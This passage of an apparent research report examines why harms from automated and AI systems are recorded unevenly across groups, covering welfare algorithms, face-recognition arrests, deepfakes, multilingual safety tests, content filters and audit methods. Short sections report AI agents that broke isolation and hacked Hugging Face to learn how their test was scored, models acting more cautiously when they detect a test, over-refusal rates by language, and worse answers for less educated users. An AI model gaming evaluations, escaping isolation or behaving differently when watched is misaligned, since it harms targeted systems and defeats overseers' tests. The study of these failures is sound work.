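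The number of victims is still in dispute. About 69,600 parents applied for redress, according to a Dutch government progress report, and each parent the government recognised as a victim received at least €30,000. In answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, the government put the budget for the whole operation at €11.3 billion. But NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the newspaper NRC concluded, from internal memos and seven sources, that at least 20,000 of the parents who were paid were not victims. If NRC is right, intense attention led to an official count that was too high, after years when it was far too low.

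Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no AI, took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. Anyone who worked for only part of the year would appear to have hidden income. For example, if a student earned A$13,000 over the summer and then claimed benefits for the rest of the year, the calculation would assign A$500 of income to every fortnight, including those in which the student earned nothing.

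Robodebt became national news within about 18 months, yet continued for almost three more years. In March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that income averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants had no way to learn of the ruling. The scheme stopped only after a test case in the Federal Court. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The press and the victims had noticed the harm early, but it continued because officials resisted correcting it.

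Michigan's unemployment agency used software to detect fraud, and many of the claimants it accused were slow to find out. The software sent questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using, and counted a failure to reply as a sign of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit. The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made without human involvement, and found that about 93% were wrong.

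The Indian state of Telangana uses software that compares records from many government databases to decide whether a household is too well off for subsidised food. *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (Al Jazeera and The Reporters' Collective, 2024) describes a rickshaw puller's family that lost its rations because the software had confused him with a car owner of a similar name. In 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck cancelled ration cards. Officials reviewed about 206,000 requests and found that some 15,500 of the households, or 7.5%, were eligible.

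These cases show that poor people suffered serious harm for years, but not that governments chose them because nobody was watching, since only people who claim benefits can lose them. A fair test would be to examine whether governments take more care when they automate checks on wealthy taxpayers, and how quickly they correct mistakes in those checks.

### Wrongful arrests after face recognition matches

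The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represents several people whom US police arrested after software matched their faces to somebody else's. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number of publicly known cases at 15 in June. At least three more people could now join them:

- Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed his lawsuit to go ahead, as reported in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).
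- A 38-year-old father in Jacksonville, Florida, called "Nick" by Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*.
- Jason Vernau, who appears in the AI Incident Database's entry on a Washington Post investigation but not on the ACLU's list.

That would make 18, though other counts are lower. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026.

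The case of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, shows how an investigation can fail to catch a false match. This account comes from his side of the lawsuit, in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). In November 2023, a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An officer photographed the surveillance footage on a computer screen, and a sergeant ran the blurry photo through face recognition software, which reported a "93% match" to Dillon. That figure is the software's measure of how similar two images are, not the probability that they show the same person.

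Police then showed a restaurant manager six photographs, and she picked Dillon. Her choice wasn't independent confirmation of the software's match. The software had searched a large database for faces resembling the suspect, whereas police chose the other five photographs because they resembled Dillon. In such a lineup, an innocent lookalike will usually be the closest match to the suspect. The manager had said that the suspect was a regular customer, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. The officer left both facts out of the warrant application. By the ACLU's count, police used a photo lineup in more than half of the 15 cases.

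The complaint gives the dates of arrest and of the first public report for 12 people, from which the delays can be calculated.

| Person | Police | Arrest | Public | Months | First public through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | February 2019 | December 2020 | 22 | Lawsuit |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | July 2019 | July 2020 | 12 | Lawsuit |
| Robert Williams | Detroit | January 2020 | June 2020 | 5 | National press |
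| Kimberlee Williams | Maryland | June 2021 | April 2026 | 58 | ACLU letters to police |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis | August 2021 | January 2025 | 41 | Washington Post |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland transit police | March 2022 | February 2023 | 11 | National press |
| Randal Quran Reid | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | November 2022 | January 2023 | 2 | Press |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | February 2023 | August 2023 | 6 | Lawsuit |
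| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix | October 2024 | January 2026 | 15 | Press |
| Trevis Williams | New York | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 | Press |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | July 2025 | March 2026 | 8 | Press |
| Beau Burgess | Orlando | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 | Press |

The median delay is nine and a half months, and the longest is nearly five years. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* describes how a bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list, and someone on it replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in two of the three counties only that the suspect had been "recognized". Those detectives may not have known that software was involved, and they did not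 mention it to the court.

Defendants seldom learn that face recognition led police to them. Over four years, Miami police ran 2,500 searches in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests, but told only 7% of the people concerned, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*. Defendants who don't know police used the software can't attribute a wrongful arrest to it, and those who plead guilty to get out of jail sooner will probably never appear on a list of wrongful arrests.

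Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black. Seven of the eight people whose cases the Washington Post knew of in January 2025 were Black (Fortune, *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias*, 2025). Several people whose cases have emerged since are white, including Dillon and Kimberlee Williams.

The racial mix could have several causes. Fortune cites an ACLU study that found Black people are more likely to be in mugshot databases and to live near police cameras, which increases their exposure. Many algorithms have also produced more false matches for them, although Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the best ones now show very small differences between groups. Black victims could also be overrepresented or underrepresented among the known cases, since reporters looking for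 racial bias may have found some of them first, while others may have had no lawyer to discover the match. With so few cases, and no count of searches by race, we can't say how much each cause contributes.

Publicity changed police behaviour in Detroit, a mostly Black city. After three wrongful arrests, a 2024 settlement barred officers from seeking a warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a photo lineup. OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that searches have fallen by 91% since 2023. But Detroit's rule did not protect people elsewhere. The Jacksonville sheriff's office, which ran the search in Dillon's case, later relied on another false match to arrest Jalil Richardson, who lost his home and his job during nearly three months in jail. Action News Jax, a local television station, broke the story in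 *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*.

False matches that don't end in an arrest can go on for longer. A shopper whom a guard follows around the store or asks to leave may never find out why. From October 2012 until July 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and the system allegedly misidentified women and Black, Latino and Asian shoppers disproportionately. The AI Incident Database's *Facial recognition systems* page dates the resulting federal settlement to December 2023, 11 years after the system started.

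### Sexual deepfakes

Cases are easier to compare when the harm is similar and only the victims differ. In January 2024, users of X posted fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift. One post drew more than 45 million views in about 17 hours before X suspended the account, and within days X blocked searches for her name. A few months earlier, a classmate had made fake nude images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and shared them on Snapchat. Berry's family needed nearly nine months and the help of a US senator's office to get them taken down.

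Swift got a much faster response, but an incomplete one because other users kept reposting the images. A faster response also doesn't mean less harm. Tens of millions of strangers saw Swift's images in less than a day. Far fewer people saw Berry's, but many of them went to her school.

In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils shared AI-generated nude images of local girls. One girl's mother, a doctor with a large social media following, spoke out in September 2023, within days of learning about the images, and the case became international news. A juvenile court gave 15 of the pupils a year's probation in July 2024. Many girls in the same position have no parent with an audience, so this case is probably a poor guide to how schools and police usually respond.

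Parents and victims also helped get the Take It Down Act passed in the United States in 2025. It requires platforms to remove intimate images, including fake ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. This should narrow the gap between celebrities and schoolgirls, but only for victims who know that an image exists and where it is. Victims may not know about images shared in private group chats.

The largest known episode involved Grok, the chatbot built into X. From late December 2025, users asked it to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. In January, X limited the feature and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

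Most of the women were not famous, yet the response took weeks instead of years. The number of images and the prominence of X's owner, Elon Musk, both helped. Grok also published its output, which matters more for measurement because outsiders could sample the images and estimate the total without waiting for a victim to complain. They can't do this with an app that sends a fake nude only to the person who requested it.

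### Fraud against individuals

Statistics on fraud rarely separate cases that involved AI, because victims usually can't tell whether software wrote a message or cloned a voice. For fraud in general, US Federal Trade Commission data for 2024 show that younger people who reported a fraud were more likely to have lost money, while older people typically lost more. About 44% of those in their twenties had lost money, compared with about 24% of those in their seventies. The median loss was a few hundred dollars for people in their twenties, around $1,000 for people in their seventies and about $1,650 for those aged 80 or over.

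The FBI's figures for the same year have a similar pattern. People aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to internet crime, out of $16.6 billion in total. Older people tend to have more savings, so criminals may target them for their money as much as for any difficulty they have defending themselves.

Dollar totals also give little weight to losses among the poor. A scam that takes $400 from someone who then can't pay the rent barely changes the national figure, and Raval's fraud cases suggest that such a person is unlikely to complain. These statistics therefore can't show whether AI-assisted fraud falls mainly on marginalized people.

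### Prominent and well-resourced victims

Wealth also attracts misuse. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers worth about $25 million in total, more than most frauds against individuals could yield.

The police described the crime publicly within weeks, but Arup did not confirm that it was the victim until May. Companies may keep quiet out of embarrassment or to avoid worrying clients, so harm to powerful victims can also go unrecorded. But these companies have the money to investigate and can usually choose whether to disclose.

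In July 2026, AI agents harmed the technology company Hugging Face without any person instructing them to. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when they broke into the company's platform, where developers share AI models. In August, the evaluation group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating on a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the test was scored.

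The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026) that California had sued OpenAI. An outside investigation appeared about a month after the intrusion and a government lawsuit about four months after it, while Dutch parents waited years for either. But the intrusion was also new and alarming, so it might have drawn the same response if the target had been a small charity with good logs.

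Driverless cars are a better test of whether attention depends on the victim or the event. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Herzberg was homeless and had little influence, but her death was international news within a day. Uber suspended its tests immediately, and federal investigators published a detailed account the next year. A death on a public road leaves physical evidence, and police routinely attend.

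In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended the company's permits 22 days later. Regulators said Cruise had not at first shown them the part of the video that showed the dragging. Even when an accident is conspicuous, regulators may depend on the company for evidence of an important part of the harm.

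Incidents that harm marginalized groups also attract very different amounts of coverage. The AI Incident Database's *Minority groups* page links 23 reports to FaceApp's racial photo filters, but only nine to a Chicago police programme that scored hundreds of thousands of residents for their risk of involvement in violence. These counts are a crude measure of attention, but like Herzberg's case, they suggest that the kind of event can affect coverage more than who the victim is.

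### Children

Harm to children draws strong public attention, even though children cannot vote, have little money, and usually depend on an adult to complain for them. Groups with little power are therefore not always overlooked.

Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed children or could plausibly have done so. Sexualization was the most common type of harm to an individual child, with 316 incidents, followed by sexual exploitation with 131. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79 and self-harm for 69. About 86% of the incidents came from the OECD's monitor, which depends on news, so the collection largely does too.

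The researchers caution that this ranking describes what gets reported. Sexual images of a child are shocking, illegal in many places and easy to describe in a headline, but incident databases tend to miss slow harms such as a growing dependence on a chatbot. The best-known case of dependence involved a 14-year-old who formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months. It became public because he died by suicide and his mother sued.

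The researchers attributed 779 incidents mainly to how people had designed, deployed or governed the product, such as offering 13-year-olds a chatbot that would discuss topics unsuitable for them. They attributed only 196 mainly to faults in the model. A company that watches only for wrong or offensive answers would overlook many of those 779 incidents.

Public sympathy for children also depends on how the harm reaches them. In the Dutch benefits scandal, authorities took children from affected families. Estimates of the number taken range from about 1,600 to the 3,104 given in Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024), although some of those removals might have happened anyway. These children received little notice for years because officials regarded their parents as fraudsters. Authorities had returned children in only 23 cases by early 2024, although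 722 families had asked for help.

### How selection distorts the known cases

Somebody eventually noticed every case described here, so even the delays before cases became public are misleading. Suppose two groups each suffer 100 wrongful arrests in the same month. In group A, half become public in the first year. In group B, two become public each year. After two years, group B's average delay looks short because it is based only on the four arrests that have become public. The other 96 are still hidden, and no calculation based on the four would reveal them.

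The face recognition cases show the same effect. At the end of 2022, only three of the 12 arrests in the table were public: those of Oliver, Parks and Robert Williams. Four others had already happened, so an analyst at that time would have missed four of the seven cases now known from those years. Arrests since the start of 2023 took a median of six months to become public, compared with 12 months for the earlier ones. Cases may be surfacing faster now that lawyers know to ask about the software, but the recent median could also be lower because the table can't yet include arrests that will take years to become public.

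The comparison between powerful and powerless victims also depends on which cases a researcher selects. A researcher looking for neglect will find it in the Telangana and Michigan cases, and one looking for attention will find it in the Swift and Hugging Face cases. The known cases prove that long neglect happens, and they often reveal which step failed. But judging how common it is would require knowing the total number of similar harms, since ten such cases out of a hundred would mean something very different from ten out of a million.

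Some of the benefit cases partly avoid this problem because officials reviewed many decisions instead of waiting for each victim to come forward. Michigan reviewed the software's fraud findings whether or not the claimant had protested, which produced an error rate as well as a list of victims. Telangana rechecked only the households that asked, which left out those that had moved away or given up. Both reviews began only after enough people had complained about the system.

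## Tests of AI systems and safeguards across languages and groups

Controlled tests can find failures that nobody has noticed or reported. Researchers can ask a model the same question in English and in Yoruba and compare the answers, even if no Yoruba speaker has complained. They see every failure in the test, so differences in how likely failures are to be recorded no longer distort the comparison.

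### Accuracy in large and small languages

Global-MMLU is a set of exam questions on many subjects in 42 languages. The AI company Anthropic reported Claude Sonnet 4.6's results on it in the model's February 2026 system card, a developer's report on its tests of a model. Sonnet 4.6 answered 92.9% of the questions correctly in English and an average of 91.0% in 15 other languages, such as French and Arabic, that have plenty of written material. The average was 83.8% in 12 languages with little such material. The lowest score was 76.7%, in Igbo, where the model gave wrong answers more than three times as often as in English. The largest gap between English and any other tested language was 16.2 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6, 10.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and 8.2 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

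The gap has since narrowed. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives newer models' results on the same test as a percentage of each model's English score. The table adds the equivalent figures for the two older models, calculated from the system card.

| Model | Swahili, relative to English | Yoruba, relative to English |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 93.6% | 86.4% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 96.9% | 93.6% |
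| Opus 4.6 | 94.7% | 86.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Fable 5.2 | 99.2% | 98.5% |

An older version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page, which used a different translation of the questions, gave Yoruba scores of 78.9% for Opus 4 and 46.1% for Haiku 3.5.

Haiku 5.5, a small model, is now about where the much larger Opus 4.6 was in February. At 87% of its English score, a model that got 90% right in English would get 78% right in Yoruba, more than doubling its errors. Users of cheaper models therefore still face a substantial gap. Anthropic ran these tests with the models reasoning for as long as they could. Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points higher that way than with reasoning switched off, so a product that limits reasoning to save money will probably make more mistakes than the table suggests.

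Accuracy seems to depend more on how much text exists in a language than on how rich its speakers are. On a separate test of Indian languages, Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.8% in Hindi, 91.7% in English, and 87.0% in Malayalam, its lowest score.

### Harmful answers and wrongful refusals

Anthropic's February system card reports two kinds of error in seven languages: helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The harmless requests touched on sensitive subjects. The table gives the results for three models in three of the languages.

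| Model | Language | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | English | 0.52% | 0.20% |
| | Arabic | 0.18% | 1.31% |
| | Hindi | 0.18% | 1.47% |
| Opus 4.6 | English | 0.90% | 0.35% |
| | Arabic | 0.13% | 1.08% |
| | Hindi | 0.23% | 1.03% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | English | 0.61% | 0.21% |
| | Arabic | 0.50% | 0.45% |
| | Hindi | 0.20% | 0.94% |

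In Arabic and Hindi, the models gave fewer harmful answers than in English but refused harmless requests more often. They were probably more cautious in those languages, not better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A company that looked only at harmful answers would conclude that Hindi speakers got the best service, although Opus 4.5 wrongly refused them seven times as often as English speakers. But all these rates are low, and all seven languages tested are widely spoken.

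Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 combines seven languages in its main results for harmful and harmless requests. On Anthropic's website, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones. A combined figure can hide a serious problem in one language. If a model failed 1% of the time in six languages and 15% of the time in the seventh, the average would be only 3%.

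Government AI institutes have tested models in some smaller languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on topics such as privacy and violent crime, and on attempts to trick the models. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but the results for every language were within about 10–15% of those for English. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in several other languages. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same type of harm, so the choice of model can matter more than the choice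 of language.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measures activity inside models, rather than their written answers, in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. A harmful request in English produces an internal signal associated with refusing. In most combinations of model and language, the same request in one of the four African languages produced a signal less than 10% as strong. This suggests that the safety training carried over poorly, though a weak signal does not establish how often a model will give a harmful answer.

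### Why tests can make models look safer

Models can often detect when they are being tested, and may then behave more cautiously than they do with ordinary users. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, examined this in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They gave four open models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each language. Some versions of each request included a note that the conversation was a formal safety test.

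The note raised refusals of harmful requests by 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English. This brought the Indian languages level with English, which implies that they were about four points behind without the note. A test that the models recognised would therefore have hidden the gap. The note also raised refusals of harmless requests, from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages but by only 1.1 points in English. Most real tests are less obviously tests, and the effect may differ in larger models or in models that reason before answering, which Garg and colleagues did not test.

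Grading is another weak point. Researchers usually have a language model grade the answers because there are too many for people to read. When Vij and colleagues compared such a grader with human reviewers, the two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in English. In the most common kind of disagreement, the grader accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. A grader that overlooks more harm in Telugu than in English will make Telugu answers look safer than they are. Garg and colleagues also found that agreement between their grader and a native speaker was lowest in Telugu, although four prompts caused most of the disagreements there.

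### Tests that vary the apparent user

Two people can also get different answers to the same question in the same language. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan et al., 2024) varied what models were told about the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. Every model tested did worse for users with less formal education or weaker English, and worst for users with both. The gap for users from outside the United States was much smaller if they were well educated. Claude, Anthropic's model, also withheld information more often from less educated users.

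They suggest that the cause may be training on human preferences, which could reward less accurate answers to less educated users. If so, more training text in a user's language would not solve the problem. Users would also struggle to notice that their answers were less accurate, since they rarely see the answers other people get. Models have changed too much since 2024 for these results to be an estimate of how current models behave, but the results are a reason to repeat the test.

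### How well content filters work

Companies use automated filters to find harmful posts and chatbot requests. A filter's *recall* is the share of harmful items it catches, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. A filter can have both low recall and a high false positive rate for the same group, which then gets less protection and more censorship.

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) found this with PolyGuard, an open filter built on a language model. Native speakers had written or checked the test cases. The hateful cases contained no slurs or swearing, and the harmless ones resembled hate, as when a post quotes an insult to condemn it. The example below applies PolyGuard's error rates to two invented groups that each post 100 hateful and 900 harmless messages of these kinds.

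| | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99.3% | 84.1% |
| Hateful messages caught | 99 | 84 |
| Hateful messages missed | 1 | 16 |
| False positive rate | 60.7% | 69.0% |
| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | 546 | 621 |

The Arabic-speaking group sees more hate and loses more legitimate posts. Loosening the filter to keep more legitimate posts would let through even more hate, and tightening it to block more hate would remove even more legitimate posts. Only a filter that classifies Arabic more accurately could reduce both errors. PolyGuard would probably flag far fewer everyday messages by mistake, because few everyday messages resemble hate.

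Sabadin and colleagues tested five filters in eleven languages. The next table gives results for four of the filters in three languages. The first number in each cell is the share of harmless cases the filter flagged, and the second is the share of hateful cases it missed.

| Filter | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
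| Qwen3Guard, small version | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, large version | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

The word list flagged no harmless Hindi posts because its Hindi words were in a different script from the posts and never matched. It therefore gave Hindi speakers no protection, but a regulator who looked only at false positives would think it treated them best.

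The researchers also calculated how often each filter scored a hateful case higher than a harmless one, a measure that does not depend on where a company sets the cut-off. Guessing would achieve 50%. The large version of Qwen3Guard averaged 81% across nine of the languages, compared with 65% for the small version. In Arabic, the large version reached only 59%, compared with 55% for the small one, and in Hindi both scored 54%. The gap between languages was therefore wider with the better filter, whereas the gap in exam accuracy narrowed as models improved. Native speakers correctly classified about 86% of the Arabic cases and 92% of the Hindi cases, with hateful and harmless cases weighted equally, so the task was not impossible in those languages.

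Arabic and Hindi each have hundreds of millions of speakers, so poor protection affects large languages as well as small ones. One limit of the study is that Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard were designed to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. Another is that two of the three researchers work for a company that builds systems for detecting online harm, though they did not test its product.

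Comparisons of many languages can also exaggerate inequality, because one language will come last by chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with the same true error rate of 10%. With 100 test cases per language, the best and worst differed by 9.2 percentage points on average, and with 400 cases by 4.6 points. They estimate that detecting a language with an error rate 10 points above the others' takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. PolyGuard's miss rate ranged from under 1% in English to 40% in Hindi, a far wider gap than chance would produce with about 140 hateful cases per language.

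In real use, recall is harder to measure than the false positive rate because someone has to check the items the filter did not flag. *Bielik Guard* (2026) found that some multilingual filters had false positive rates of 16–17% on real Polish prompts. It could not report recall because people had checked only the texts that at least one filter had flagged. A company that reviews only flagged posts or user appeals cannot measure recall for the same reason.

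Commercial filters have trouble with local speech too. *LionGuard 2* (2025) compared seven moderation systems, including products from OpenAI, Amazon and Google, on 17 sets of examples, most of them specific to one place. The systems' overall scores, which combine the share of harmful examples they caught with the share of their flags that were correct, ranged from 30% to 70%. A low score doesn't show whether a system mostly misses harm or mostly flags harmless speech.

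The choice of languages for a test can also leave people out. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its test cases on AI regulations in their original languages, which avoids machine translation errors but favours places that have published such rules. None of its 13 language settings, which include Turkish, Korean and Canadian French, is among the 12 languages with little written material in Anthropic's table.

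Companies' own misuse filters are harder to assess from outside. Anthropic acknowledges in its September system card that its cybersecurity filters block some harmless uses. It tested harmful requests without the additional filters in its products, so the results can't show whether those filters make more mistakes in some languages than in others.

### Deepfake detectors and skin tone

Deepfake detectors give each image a score and label it fake if the score is above a threshold. If genuine photographs of one group tend to score higher, a single threshold will wrongly label more of them as fake. *FairReL* (2026) found such differences among six demographic groups in a widely used type of detector.

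*Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found deepfake detectors had widely different error rates across racial groups and performed worse on darker skin. One likely cause is that the images used to train detectors were overwhelmingly of white people, so a detector might learn to treat an unfamiliar skin texture as a sign of manipulation.

Developers can reduce the problem. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026) compared a new training method with ten existing detectors on more than a million images, across six groups defined by gender and skin tone. The new method kept the false positive rate below 2.5%, and the differences between groups were a fraction of those under the strongest competing method. However, this was a laboratory result, and it does not show which detectors newsrooms or platforms use.

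A false positive can discredit a real video of police violence, while a missed deepfake can leave a woman unable to prove that a nude image of her is fake. The AI Incident Database's *Bias in AI Deepfake Detection Undermines Election Security in Global South* records complaints that detectors work less well on faces and speech from outside the West. The entry is based on a single WIRED article, so the evidence for the problem comes mainly from the controlled studies.

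### What platforms must disclose in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to report the number of human moderators and the accuracy of automated moderation for each official language of the member states. These figures could reveal gaps that no user has complained about, but they can be misread.

The number of moderators means little unless the amount of content is also known. For example, a hypothetical platform with 100 moderators for 50 million German posts has two per million, while one with four moderators for a million Estonian posts has four per million. Accuracy figures also depend on how a platform finds its errors. If it counts only removals that users successfully appealed, it will miss harmful posts it never removed and wrongful removals nobody contested.

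The breakdown by official language also leaves out many of the people most likely to be neglected. For example, a Syrian refugee in Germany may post in Arabic or Kurdish, which the duty to report by language does not cover.

### From failure rates to harm

A higher failure rate in a test leads to more harm only if people use the system in ways that expose them to the failure. If Hindi speakers sent 100,000 harmless but sensitive requests to Opus 4.6 and English speakers sent a million, the model would wrongly refuse about 1,030 requests in Hindi and 3,500 in English at the rates in Anthropic's test. Most of the refusals would be in English, even though the rate is higher in Hindi. Test requests also differ from real ones, and a wrong answer to an exam question does less damage than a wrong answer about a drug dose.

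A model's weakness in a neglected language can harm people who don't speak it, as well as those who do. If a model gives a Yoruba speaker a wrong answer or a needless refusal, that speaker is the most likely victim. But if a model agrees to write a scam because the request was in Hausa, the scammer can translate the result and send it to people in any country.

Better performance can also increase use. Someone who finds that a chatbot writes poor Yoruba may stop using it, and start again when it improves. The total number of failures can then rise even as the failure rate falls, as Mengesha and colleagues estimated for chatbot conversations about self-harm. Developers know how many conversations they handle, and could estimate how many are in each language and what they are about. Publishing those numbers alongside test results would let outsiders estimate how many failures each group of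 speakers encounters.

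## How the coverage of monitoring could be audited

An audit of coverage would estimate the share of each group's harms that a monitor catches. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, recommend regular audits of AI incident databases to find misreported and misclassified incidents. Those audits check existing entries, so a database could pass with every entry correct and still contain nothing about harm to migrants.

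An auditor can count a group's recorded harms but has to estimate how many went unrecorded. Five methods can help.

| Method | What it measures | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure counts | How many opportunities for harm each group had | Numbers of decisions or conversations by group |
| Capture-recapture | The total number of harms, from the overlap between two lists | Two unrelated lists of incidents, with enough detail to match entries |
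| Random samples | Each group's harm rate | Case files, and reviewers who can recognise the harm |
| Planted cases and paired testers | Whether the monitor catches a known problem, or whether a system treats similar people differently | Realistic test cases and legal permission to use them |
| Independent second channel | What share of harms known from another source reached the record | Surveys, court files or system logs |

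### Exposure counts by group

Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count, and over what period. For tenant-screening software, the question might be, "Among people who apply for a flat through the system, how many does it confuse with somebody else each year?" An auditor can ask the same question about Spanish-speaking applicants by changing only the group at risk.

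Auditors can use exposure counts to find gaps in the record worth investigating, though the counts alone don't reveal coverage. In the earlier example, group A had 100 recorded harms in a million decisions. At the same recorded rate, group B would have had 20 in its 200,000 decisions, but it had six. Chance alone would produce six or fewer only about once in 4,000 times, so either B suffers less harm or the record misses more of it. A group with only 5,000 decisions would be expected to have 0.5 recorded harms, so an auditor would learn almost nothing from finding none.

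A system's operator can usually count its decisions, while outsiders often have to estimate them. Mengesha and colleagues prefer direct measurement, then a combination of partial sources, then a range suggested by experts. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no estimate.

Their work on chatbots and self-harm shows how many steps an outside estimate can take. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, scaled the figure up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, and kept the 18% of users who were in the United States. This gave about 243 million weekly US users by December 2025. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, about 365,000 of them had conversations each week that showed signs of suicidal intent. An auditor estimating the number for Spanish speakers would need a figure specific to that group at every step. If each of four inputs could be wrong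 by a factor of 1.5, the result could be wrong by a factor of five.

A narrow question can also have too few matching incidents. Mengesha and colleagues treat many partial matches as a sign that the question may be too specific and that the analyst can revise it. This is reasonable for tracking a whole population, but questions about a neglected group will often have few full matches. An auditor who follows this advice may widen the question until it no longer mentions the group.

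Mengesha and colleagues also use the label "concentrating" differently from this report. They apply it when harm per exposure rises between two periods while exposure falls. If a lender cut its use of a model from a million decisions a year to 500,000 and the number of harms stayed at 1,000, the label would apply even if every group faced the same risk. The label would never apply to a group whose harm rate was three times everyone else's for ten years if that group's exposure kept growing.

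### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch, releasing it, and counting the tagged fish in a second catch. Two lists of incidents can serve as the two catches. Suppose that they contain 400 and 300 incidents that harmed one group, and that 100 incidents are on both. A third of the second list is therefore also on the first. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first list must contain about a third of them, which puts the total at about 1,200. In general:

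**N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m**

Here N is the total number of incidents, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of incidents on both. The lists contain 600 different incidents (400 + 300 − 100), so together they cover 50% of the total.

For a second group, the lists contain 20 and 15 incidents and share 10. The formula gives a total of 30. Together the lists contain 25 different incidents, so coverage seems to be 83%, much better than for the first group.

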